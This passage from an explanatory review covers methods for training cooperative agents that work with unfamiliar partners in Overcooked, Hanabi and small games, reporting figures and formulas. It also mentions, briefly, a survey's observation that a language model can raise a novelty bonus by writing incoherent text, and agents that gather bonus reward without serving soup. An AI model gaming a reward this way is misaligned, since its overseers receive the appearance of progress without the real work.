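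The method also helped in a first-person maze where the goal could be in four places during training and 14 during testing. In two simulated robot tasks, when the agent received the robot's exact position, the gain was slight and possibly due to chance. When the agent had to rely on images, the gain was significant in one of the tasks.

### More exploration is not always better

Four Rooms is small enough to list every state and calculate its true value, so Weltevrede and colleagues could check the accuracy of the DQN's value estimates. The agent with Jiang and colleagues' varied coefficients explored a larger share of the possible states and actions than the Explore-Go agent, but it did worse in the new layouts and its value estimates were much less accurate. Increasing an ordinary DQN's exploration coefficient from 0.01 to 0.5 had a similar effect.

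The explanation lies in how a DQN learns. Its training target for an action is

$$R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The second term is the network's estimate of what the best next action is worth. An exploring agent often takes a different next action, so that estimate may never be tested. The agent then has data from many states but learns wrong values for them. Explore-Go avoids much of this problem because the main agent continues from the unusual state and gets data on the results of its own choices. When the researchers also trained the DQN on data from the exploring phase, its value estimates became less accurate and its test scores fell. This supports their explanation that inaccurate values cause the lower scores, though they don't claim to have proved it.

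The problem is in one way easier for an Overcooked agent that stays in one kitchen than for an agent in Four Rooms. Weltevrede and colleagues distinguish states that are reachable in training from those that no policy could reach, such as a maze with different doorways. A policy that is optimal from every reachable state is also optimal when a test starts in one of them. Plates scattered over the counters are reachable, since two copies of the agent could put them there. An unfamiliar partner in the same kitchen has the same six actions as a copy, so it can only create states that exploration could have reached.

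In an Overcooked version of Explore-Go, a pair of exploring chefs would play for up to 100 timesteps at the start of each episode, and then two copies of the agent would take over. Exploration would take up an average of 50 of the episode's 400 timesteps. As with other varied starts, the two copies would keep any convention they shared.

### Random actions and cross-play

Entropy regularisation has produced the strongest results with unfamiliar partners. The plate game from earlier shows how it can help. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, show that if training with an entropy coefficient $\alpha$ settles down, and the policy has a separate set of probabilities for each situation, then

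$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

In the plate game, Alice expects 10 points from the routine and about 8 from leaving a plate if Bob responds well. With $\alpha = 0.1$, she leaves a plate about once in 500 million games, so Bob gets almost no practice at responding. With $\alpha = 1$, she leaves one in about 12% of games, and Bob learns to respond by carrying on cooking more than 99.9% of the time. After training, the designer can make both players always choose their most likely action. Alice then keeps to the routine, but Bob would still carry on cooking if she left a plate.

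High entropy can also prevent arbitrary conventions. Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, every training run reaches the same policy whatever its starting weights. This policy gives equivalent options equal probability, so it chooses left as often as right if the game gives no reason to favor either. The proof assumes that the policy is stored as a table and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the proof to noisy gradients and steps of ordinary size, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake in it.

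In Hanabi, the researchers trained PPO agents with different entropy coefficients and then made each agent always choose its most likely action. Scores are out of 25.

| Players | Low $\alpha$: self-play | Low $\alpha$: cross-play | High $\alpha$: self-play | High $\alpha$: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Three | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| Four | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
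| Five | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low entropy coefficient is 0.01, and the high one is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. Each setting had only four or five training runs, but the differences in cross-play are far too large to be chance. A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. In the two-player game, ordinary PPO with high entropy beat the previous best cross-play score of 24.30, which came from a more elaborate version of off-belief learning.

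In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues trained 48 agents for each coefficient and found that cross-play scores sometimes kept rising up to a coefficient of 0.5. The earlier Overcooked studies they cite, including Gessler and colleagues', used at most 0.1 and in some cases only 0.005. Part of the cross-play gap in those studies may therefore come from researchers choosing the coefficient with only self-play in mind.

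A similar pattern appears in competitive games with hidden information. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) finds that agents are hardest to exploit with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01.

### Where high entropy stops working

Forkel and colleagues also give games in which this approach fails. In their version of the Cat-Dog game, removing the barrier carries a 3-point penalty and either player can bail out for 1 point. With $\alpha$ between 8.1 and 8.5, Alice learns to remove the barrier and Bob learns not to guess from the light. Entropy regularisation produces this result by keeping Alice and Bob from settling on a code. The result can't come from Bob seeing more states, since he also sees the light both on and off in ordinary self-play.

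When the penalty for removing the barrier is 8 points, the best policy for strangers is still to remove it, which earns 2 points in total. But an Alice trained with high entropy bails out for 1 point because her training partner is unreliable. With $\alpha = 8.3$, the formula above implies that a Bob who sees the pet earns about 6.6 points on average instead of 10. Removing the barrier is then worth about 3.6 points with the lower penalty and −1.4 with the 8-point penalty. A lower $\alpha$ would make Bob more reliable, but he and Alice would settle on a code for the light.

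Another example is a matching game in which two options are worth 3 points and a third is worth 2. Strangers should choose the third because it is the only option with its value. With high entropy, agents learn to favour the first two equally, so they match half the time and score 1.5 on average. The lever game with one 0.9 lever has the same structure, so high entropy would probably fail there too.

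In Yokai, a cooperative memory game with hidden cards, Forkel and colleagues closed the cross-play gap only by raising the coefficient so high that the agents could no longer learn to play. A smaller increase is still worthwhile. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* reports that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 improved self-play in Yokai with all three types of network tested.

The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on how it is calculated. PPO's term rewards randomness only in the agent's current action. Soft actor-critic and similar algorithms also reward actions that lead to states where the agent can be random later. Forkel and colleagues construct a game in which two players who agree on an arbitrary convention reach an extra round with ten meaningless actions. A bonus that counts later randomness rewards them for adopting the convention, and a larger coefficient increases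 that reward.

None of these studies measures state robustness and partner robustness separately. The agents had no partner in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Weltevrede and colleagues. Forkel and colleagues report self-play and cross-play scores, but a higher cross-play score could come from wider coverage, fewer arbitrary conventions or both. Wider coverage is a plausible explanation in Overcooked, where Gessler and colleagues closed much of the gap by varying the starting states. The partners in the cross-play tests had also trained with high entropy, so the scores don't measure how the agents would do with a person who has a firm habit. Running the four-cell test at several entropy coefficients would be an easy way to find out which kind of robustness improves.

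Jing and colleagues call for tests that separate new teammates from new layouts, which would help with the same problem. Lucas and Allen's Any-Play (2022), an earlier method that *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* cites, does use an intrinsic reward specifically to prepare agents for new partners. However, it rewards variety in how a team plays rather than the novelty of states.

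### How a bonus can go wrong

A bonus for surprise can attract an agent to anything random. In OvercookedV2, where the recipe changes unpredictably, a chef rewarded whenever it failed to predict the next state could collect bonuses for the whole episode by standing at the recipe indicator. Jiang and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, which more experience reduces, from uncertainty that comes from chance, which it does not. In Procgen, two methods whose bonus combined both kinds scored worse than a plain DQN, although they do well in Atari games.

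Language models have a version of this problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that if the novelty score depends on how unusual the words are, a model can raise it by writing incoherent text. In either case, a warning sign is a bonus that stays high in a situation the agent has met thousands of times.

A partner can also be a source of novelty. Suppose the other chef can stand on 15 tiles, face four ways and hold nothing, an onion, a dish or a soup. An agent with a count bonus can then see up to 240 different states while standing still. If the partner is also learning, its changing behaviour keeps producing new states. These states may be useful for practice, but the agent is learning to watch instead of cook. To check for this, a designer can freeze the partner's policy and see whether an idle agent's bonus soon falls.

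The bonus can also outweigh the game's score. Two good chefs earn around 200 points in a 400-timestep episode in the easier kitchens. With a count bonus and $\beta = 1$, a chef who reaches a new state at every timestep earns 400. Plates and onions can be arranged in enough ways for this to continue for many episodes, so training may produce a chef who rearranges the kitchen and never serves soup. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same chef would earn only 4 points from the bonus. If the total reward rises while the number of deliveries falls, $\beta$ is too high, so designers should record the two rewards separately. Explore-Go reduces this risk because the exploring policy can have a large bonus while the main agent trains mostly or entirely on the game's score.

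In self-play, two copies of an agent may learn to explore only as a team, which is desirable for some tasks. *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior* (Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues, 2020) rewards pairs of actions whose joint effect differs from what one would predict from each agent separately. This helped simulated robots learn tasks that neither could do alone, such as manipulating an object with two arms. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses novelty bonuses to make agents explore together. In Forced Coordination, such a bonus might help the chefs discover that they can pass onions over the counter.

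An unfamiliar partner usually disturbs the kitchen while the agent is trying to cook. If the agent has seen plates on the counters only while its copy was also exploring, it has learned the value of its actions there only alongside a chef who isn't making soup. A designer can test whether the agent depends on its copy to explore by pairing the exploring agent with a frozen partner that plays normally and counting the different states they reach. A much lower count than with the exploring copy means that it does. Letting only one of the two chefs explore in each training episode would give the other practice at cooking while its partner disturbs the kitchen.

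## Varying layouts and partners

A state in Overcooked includes the positions of the walls, pots and dispensers as well as those of the chefs. A new kitchen layout is therefore a new starting state in a game whose rules for moving, cooking and scoring stay the same. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, define layouts in this way. Each kitchen $m$ has its own starting-state distribution $\rho_m$, and they train one agent by self-play to maximise its average score over many kitchens:

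$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[J(\pi, \pi; \rho_m)\right]$$

Varying the layout extends the idea of random starts. But walls never move during an episode, so an agent training in other kitchens never sees a state that it could meet in its own. Those kitchens help only if the network learns something in them that also applies in its own kitchen. In a single kitchen, an agent can score well by memorising a route, such as walking to the third tile from the left and pressing "interact". That route fails in a kitchen where the pot is somewhere else, so an agent that trains in many kitchens has to pay attention to where the pot is.

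### Two players, two destinations

Jha and colleagues first tried this in a small game called Dual Destination. Two players start on opposite sides of an open grid with two green squares. They lose 1 point every timestep and earn 3 points per timestep while they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both players. Two copies trained together settle on who takes which square, but agents from separate runs often can't coordinate.

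An ideal pair loses 1 point in each of the 3 timesteps it needs to reach the squares, then gains 2 points in each of the remaining 97, for a total of 191 out of a nominal 200, or 0.955. Agents trained with random squares and random starting positions averaged 0.931 with partners from other runs, even though they had never trained on the fixed version. Each timestep of delay lowers the score by 3 points, so their shortfall of about 5 points is equivalent to a delay of one or two timesteps.

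These agents could work with a stranger despite never having practised with one. A likely reason is that random starting positions usually leave one player closer to one of the squares. If a stranger steps towards the upper square, the position resembles many training episodes in which the partner started nearer to that square, so the agent heads for the lower one.

Agents trained by fictitious co-play, which uses a population of self-play partners, did better than ordinary self-play agents in the fixed game but failed when the squares moved. A harder version had two green and two pink squares, and the players had to occupy both squares of one colour. In this version, the layout-trained agents' score in the fixed game fell to 0.404, compared with 0.251 for fictitious co-play and 0.083 for self-play. The harder version has four equally good solutions instead of two, which may have left more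 room for clashing conventions, although it is also harder to learn.

### Generated kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and places dispensers, pots and serving areas at random, with at least one of each within reach of a chef. It can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. They excluded the original five from training and trained six agents with each method, for 3 billion timesteps per agent.

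The competing agents trained directly in the test kitchens, using self-play, fictitious co-play or E3T. E3T is a form of self-play that makes the partner's actions partly random and trains an extra network to predict them.

In cross-play, the layout-trained agents averaged about 131 points over five kitchens they had never seen, more than any of the competing methods. Another 100 million timesteps of self-play in the test kitchen raised their score but made them worse in 100 other new kitchens. The fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero in those 100 kitchens, which is unsurprising because each had trained in only one.

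A high cross-play score might just mean that all six agents had learned the same habit, such as always walking clockwise, so Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods. The layout-trained agents cooked with partners from other methods about as well as the population-trained agents did. In Counter Circuit, a self-play agent that circled clockwise struggled with one that circled anticlockwise, but a layout-trained agent could work with either.

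The researchers then had 80 people play with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. E3T agents earned the most points but, unlike the layout-trained agents, they had trained in those kitchens. The layout-trained agents scored significantly more than the fictitious co-play agents (p < .001) and collided with people least often. People also rated them the most adaptable and the least frustrating. Jha and colleagues observed that these agents readily get out of the way, which can lower the score if the person has a poor plan.

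### Blocking states in one kitchen

A designer may have only one layout to train in. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* describes a way to imitate a change of layout without moving anything. The training procedure picks a state $\tilde{s}$ from earlier play and penalises a pair of practice agents for coming near it:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s' - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

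Here $s'$ is the state the pair has just reached, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $\tilde{s}$ has a chef in the top corner of the ring, the practice agents learn to cook while avoiding that corner, much as if it contained a wall. One network controls all of these practice agents and receives the blocked state as an extra input.

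The main agent trains in the ordinary kitchen without penalties. Its partner is a copy of itself in about half the episodes and a practice agent in the rest. The method therefore uses imaginary layouts to produce varied partners.

Some states are unsuitable for blocking. A pair that can't go near the dish dispenser will deliver almost nothing, and the main agent learns little from such a partner. The procedure estimates the drop in value $\Delta V$ from blocking each state, and late in training chooses states with probability proportional to $e^{-\Delta V}$. A state whose blocking lowers the value by 0.5 is about 12 times as likely to be chosen as one whose blocking lowers it by 3.

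The table shows scores with copies, then with agents from other runs, for five of the methods the researchers tested.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 200 / 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 128 / 140 |
| E3T | 121 / 38 | 181 / 98 | 234 / 165 | 176 / 105 |
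| Generated kitchens | 82 / 52 | 203 / 175 | 221 / 219 | 112 / 81 |
| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 193 / 160 |

State blocking has the best cross-play score in every column. In Counter Circuit, removing the practice agents lowered that score from 168 to 38, close to the score for plain self-play, so the varied partners account for most of the improvement. The researchers tuned state blocking for each environment but ran the other methods with their published settings, which may have widened state blocking's lead. In a study with 40 people, state blocking earned the highest scores in all five kitchens and caused the fewest collisions per delivery.

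State blocking also helped in a game where four players start in the centre of a grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the players to the goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs, while agents trained with state blocking scored 982 and 957, respectively.

The table also weakens Jha and colleagues' conclusion that varied layouts can do more for cross-play than varied partners. Agents trained in generated kitchens beat self-play in all four columns but beat fictitious co-play only in Coordination Ring. They average 132 in cross-play, close to the 131 that Jha and colleagues report for five kitchens. The two studies may therefore disagree mainly because the study behind the table trained better fictitious co-play agents.

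### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues developed fictitious co-play to prepare agents for people without using any human data. The method has two stages. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at three points: before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. They then froze these 96 policies and trained a new agent to do well with all of them on average:

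$$\max_\pi \; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{\mu \in P} J(\pi, \mu)$$

where $P$ is the set of frozen partners. The separate runs supply partners with different conventions, and the earlier versions supply partners who play badly. Because the partners are frozen, they can't adapt to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them.

The earlier versions mattered a great deal. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 timesteps across the five kitchens.

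| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with final versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Untrained partners act almost at random, so they have no conventions for an agent to clash with. An agent that delivers only one soup with them must be failing for another reason, probably because it can't handle the states they cause or can't do their share of the work. Part of the benefit of fictitious co-play therefore seems to come from better state robustness, much as practice with a random partner helped Bob in the Button Game.

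In Strouse and colleagues' study with people, fictitious co-play agents scored higher than agents trained with a human clone, and people preferred them. The fictitious co-play agents also used both pots almost equally, as people do, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

However, training with varied partners can lower an agent's score when it plays with a copy of itself. In the state-blocking comparison, fictitious co-play raised the cross-play score in Counter Circuit from 32 to 107 but lowered the self-play score from 158 to 103. In OvercookedV2, where one chef has to tell the other the recipe, fictitious co-play scored low in both self-play and cross-play.

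### Other-play

Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed when they introduced zero-shot coordination, tries to prevent arbitrary conventions without building a population. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. The agent then trains with a copy of itself that sees the game under a randomly chosen relabelling $\phi$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\right]$$

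In the lever game with one 0.9 lever, any relabelling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. An agent that favours one of the nine will rarely match a copy of itself whose levers have been relabelled. The 0.9 lever stays the same under every relabelling, so training leads the agent to choose it.

Other-play works only against conventions that a symmetry of the environment would change. If a kitchen's dispensers are placed asymmetrically, no relabelling swaps clockwise and anticlockwise while leaving everything else unchanged. An agent trained by other-play can therefore still settle on one direction, even if the two are almost equally good. Other-play also does little to widen the range of states the agent sees in training, because its partner is still a version of the same agent and is just as predictable.

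### Difficult partners that still cooperate

A population includes only the partners that training happens to produce. Competitive games suggest searching for the partner with whom the agent does worst, but in Overcooked that partner would simply block the serving area. The same thing happens in a small game with three possible partners:

| | Partner walks clockwise | Partner walks anticlockwise | Partner blocks the serving area |
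|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks clockwise | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent walks anticlockwise | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) use a game with this structure and call the problem self-sabotage. They address it by allowing only rational partners, meaning those whose policy is a best response to at least one policy the agent could have. Walking anticlockwise is allowed because it is the best response to an agent that does the same, but blocking the serving area is excluded because it is never a best response. The hardest remaining partner is one who walks in the opposite direction to the agent, and an agent that chooses each direction half the time is guaranteed to average at least 0.5.

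In a large game, nobody can check directly whether a policy is a best response to something. Lauffer and colleagues solve this by training the difficult partner alongside another policy, called a manipulator. The partner learns only to score well with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to play in ways that make the partner score badly with the agent. If the agent walks clockwise, for example, the manipulator can walk anticlockwise, so that the partner learns to walk anticlockwise too. The training procedure computes gradients through the partner's updates to find out how the manipulator's play affects what the partner learns, which takes a lot of computation.

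A partner that has practised only with its manipulator might fail with the agent because the agent leads it into unfamiliar states. The manipulator could exploit this to produce a partner that is merely fragile. To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues have the partner play some of its training games with the agent, at a low weight.

They used this method to attack a self-play agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself in Cramped Room, and found a partner with which it scored only 4.6. The agent relied on the chefs moving round each other clockwise, but the partner moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to give way. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents had almost no cross-play gap in this kitchen. Agents from separate runs can evidently share a habit that a reasonable new partner would not have.

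The researchers also used the method to train pairs of agents that score well with their copies but as badly as possible with each other. Two earlier methods with this goal produced agents that scored 220 and 240 with their copies in Cramped Room but only about 2 points with each other. These agents kept their scores with each other low by standing in front of the plate dispenser. With the rationality requirement, the agents scored 240 both with their copies and with each other, so the earlier low scores had come from sabotage.

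Training to find such clashes also makes the agents better at handling them. In Forced Coordination, when the resulting agents played the chef who picks up the onions, they worked almost perfectly with partners from every method tested. Self-play agents trained with a high entropy coefficient worked well with one another on this layout, but failed completely with self-play agents trained with a lower one. Agents with high entropy can therefore have a small cross-play gap and still do badly with a partner that plays differently.

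The results were less consistent in a game where two players who can't see each other must collect coins of the same colour. One attack was to find partners with whom another agent did well but the tested agent did badly, which is close to maximising the loss $L$. This cut a self-play agent's score from 0.98 to 0.16. An agent trained against this kind of attack still scored 0.84, but an agent trained by the method that did well in Overcooked scored 0.25.

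### Planning for a slightly worse partner

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, limit the adversary differently. Their adversary may depart from the way the training partner actually plays, but it pays a price for doing so. The agent maximises

$$\min_{p}\left[U(\pi, p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \mu)\right]$$

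where $U$ is the agent's expected payoff, $\mu$ is the training partner's policy, $p$ is the adversary's, and the KL divergence measures how much $p$ differs from $\mu$. The number $\tau$ is the agent's aversion to risk. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the agent expects its usual partner, and as $\tau$ grows, it prepares for almost any partner.

Qu and colleagues focus mainly on free-riding, in which one agent leaves the work to the other. In one of their examples, both players receive 1 point if at least one of them does a job, and each player who does it loses 0.4 points. If the partner does the job 95% of the time, an agent that does nothing averages 0.95 points, while one that does the job always gets 0.6, so an ordinary agent does nothing.

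For a risk-averse agent, the minimum above has a simple formula, which Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, also give:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[e^{-\tau u}\right]$$

where $u$ is the agent's payoff. With $\tau = 1$, doing nothing is worth 0.92, so the agent still free-rides. With $\tau = 10$, it is worth only 0.30, so the agent does the job. Qu and colleagues prove that in two-player games of this kind, enough risk aversion rules out any given amount of free-riding.

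A modified version of Overcooked encourages free-riding because each chef loses reward for its own steps and collisions. In all 30 training runs without risk aversion, one chef learned to stand still while the other worked. When cross-play paired two chefs that had learned to stand still, they got little done. With risk aversion, both chefs worked, and their scores barely fell in cross-play. Standard Overcooked has no such individual penalties, so the benefit of risk aversion might be smaller there.

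The researchers also trained language models to debate mathematics problems in pairs. With risk-averse training, the share of problems that both models answered correctly rose by 2 to 14 percentage points when they were paired with models of a different size.

This method is less suited to strangers with entirely different conventions, because the adversary has to stay close to the usual partner. If the usual partner walks anticlockwise one time in a thousand, an adversary that always does so incurs a penalty of $\ln(1000)/\tau$, or about 0.7 points with $\tau = 10$. The penalty is infinite if the usual partner never walks anticlockwise. Lauffer and colleagues' method can find the anticlockwise partner in either case.

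### Can varied layouts replace varied partners?

Jha and colleagues' agents trained only with copies of themselves in generated kitchens, yet cooperated with strangers. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a task where varying the layout does not replace training with a population of partners. Two players on a grid must both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions did well with familiar partners when the goals moved, but their scores dropped with new partners. When both the goals and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as high as agents trained with varied goals and varied partners.

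This seems to contradict the Dual Destination result, but some conventions survive a change of layout better than others. "Take the square on the left side of the grid" stops working when both squares are on the right, whereas "meet at the upper goal" works wherever the goals are. Two copies of an agent therefore have little reason to abandon the second rule when the goals move, even though it clashes with a stranger's "meet at the left-hand goal". Varying the layout can thus remove conventions that depend on a particular place and leave general ones that are just as arbitrary.

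Zhang and colleagues found such differences in Overcooked too. They trained eight agents in generated kitchens and compared their choices in identical states. In Coordination Ring, some preferred to carry an onion clockwise and others anticlockwise. They also measured how much the agents' action probabilities differed in each kitchen. The agents trained in generated kitchens differed about a third less than ordinary self-play agents in Coordination Ring, but more in Asymmetric Advantages. Layout variety alone had therefore not led the agents to a common way of playing.

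Cross-Environment Co-Play applies fictitious co-play to generated kitchens. The researchers train several agents by self-play across many kitchens and save early, middle and late versions of six of them. A new agent then trains with these frozen versions as partners, again across many kitchens.

Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's partly random partners to their generated kitchens. The agents learned much more slowly, and their average over the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The researchers suspected that random partners in ever-changing kitchens require a larger network and longer training.

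Zhang and colleagues instead gave the agent a second task, which is to predict the next state. One part of the network summarises the game so far as a list of numbers $z$. From $z$ and the agent's own action $a_t$, another part predicts the state that follows. Training maximises the score minus a multiple of the prediction loss

$$-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z, a_t)$$

The next state depends on both the agent's and the partner's actions, so a network must learn something about the partner to predict it well. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

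The summary $z$ does contain information about the partner. A simple classifier could predict from $z$ whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same classifier didn't work on agents trained only with varied layouts. The agent also used this information. In one position in Coordination Ring, it held an onion while one pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, it usually put the onion in the nearer pot, since the partner would probably bring the last one. With a weak partner, it went to the farther pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. However, Zhang and colleagues note that $z$ reflects the partner's general skill rather than its specific intentions.

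In their final test, 73 people each played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agents trained with both varied layouts and varied partners earned the highest average score, although they had never trained in those kitchens. People also rated them the most adaptable and the least frustrating. The study included neither state blocking nor E3T, which had outscored the layout-trained agents when paired with people in Jha and colleagues' study.

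The comparison with layout variety alone is also somewhat uneven. The new agent has both varied partners and the prediction task, so the result with people doesn't show how much each contributes. Training six partners and the final agent for 3 billion timesteps each takes 21 billion in total, seven times as many as training one agent on varied layouts. Jha and colleagues' agents were still improving after 3 billion timesteps, so longer training in generated kitchens might close some of the gap in Overcooked. It would probably not help in the foraging task if the agents there have learned rules that work in every layout.

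### When the past depends on the partner

In the standard Overcooked kitchens, both chefs see everything, so an agent can choose a sensible action from the current state and a guess about what its partner will do next. With hidden information, it also has to interpret what its partner has already done. If $h$ is the hidden information and $a$ is an action that the partner took, Bayes' rule gives

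$$P(h \mid a) \propto \mu(a \mid h)\, P(h)$$

The partner's policy $\mu$ is part of the formula. Suppose a Hanabi player's newest card has a 30% chance of being safe to play, and the partner hints "red". If the partner always gives this hint when the card is safe and one time in ten when it isn't, the chance rises to 81%. If the partner gives the hint equally often whether or not the card is safe, the chance stays at 30%. The player should play the card only with the first partner, even though it sees the same cards and hint with both. As in the Cat-Dog game, practising from more starting states doesn't help.

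Off-belief learning, Hu and colleagues' method for the Cat-Dog game, avoids the problem by interpreting past actions as if a fixed policy had produced them. *Off-Team Learning*, by Cui, Hu and colleagues, describes how this works in Hanabi. At the first level, that policy is random, so the agent infers nothing from a hint beyond its literal content. A second network, the belief model, predicts the hidden cards on that assumption, and the agent learns from simulated continuations of the game with those cards. At the next level, the agent interprets past actions as those of a first-level agent, and so on. Conventions can then develop, but each level builds on the one below instead of on an arbitrary code.

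Even this method runs into unfamiliar states, because the belief model learns from games between agents of one level but has to interpret games played by agents of the next. Simply training it on the new games would teach it what the new agents' moves mean, which is the wrong interpretation. Cui and colleagues' off-team belief learning instead trains the belief model on situations from the new agents' games, but has it interpret them according to the older policy.

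They tested this in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives instead of three, which increases the difference between levels. In one experiment, the ordinary belief model eventually produced a possible hand in only about 83% of timesteps, and in the rest it produced cards that contradicted what the players already knew. The off-team model produced a possible hand more than 99.5% of the time.

The same idea extends to training the agent itself. In off-team off-belief learning, the agent plays with a different partner but still interprets that partner's moves according to the fixed policy. It can therefore become familiar with the situations the partner creates without learning the partner's conventions.

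### The cost of preparing for everyone

Suppose two players must each say "heads" or "tails" without talking first, and they score 1 point if they say the same word. With one known partner, an agent can always score 1. If 80% of people say "heads", an agent paired with a random person can average 0.8 by saying "heads" too. With an arbitrary partner, no choice is better than a coin toss.

More generally, let $P$ be the set of partners an agent has to be ready for. The best score it can guarantee is

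$$V(P) = \max_\pi \min_{\mu \in P} J(\pi, \mu)$$

Adding a partner to $P$ can lower this number but never raise it. A wider training population therefore helps only as far as it resembles the partners the agent will meet. A larger network might play well with a population as varied as Knott and colleagues' planners, but no network can guarantee more than half a point in the heads-or-tails game if either word is possible.

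Repeating the game changes this. If the partner always says the same word, an agent that copies the partner's last word loses at most the first round. But if two agents copy each other and one starts with "heads" and the other with "tails", they swap words every round and never match. If each instead tosses a coin after a mismatch to decide whether to switch, they match after two more rounds on average and can then keep that word. They don't need to agree on a word beforehand, but each needs a way of adapting that works when the other is adapting too.
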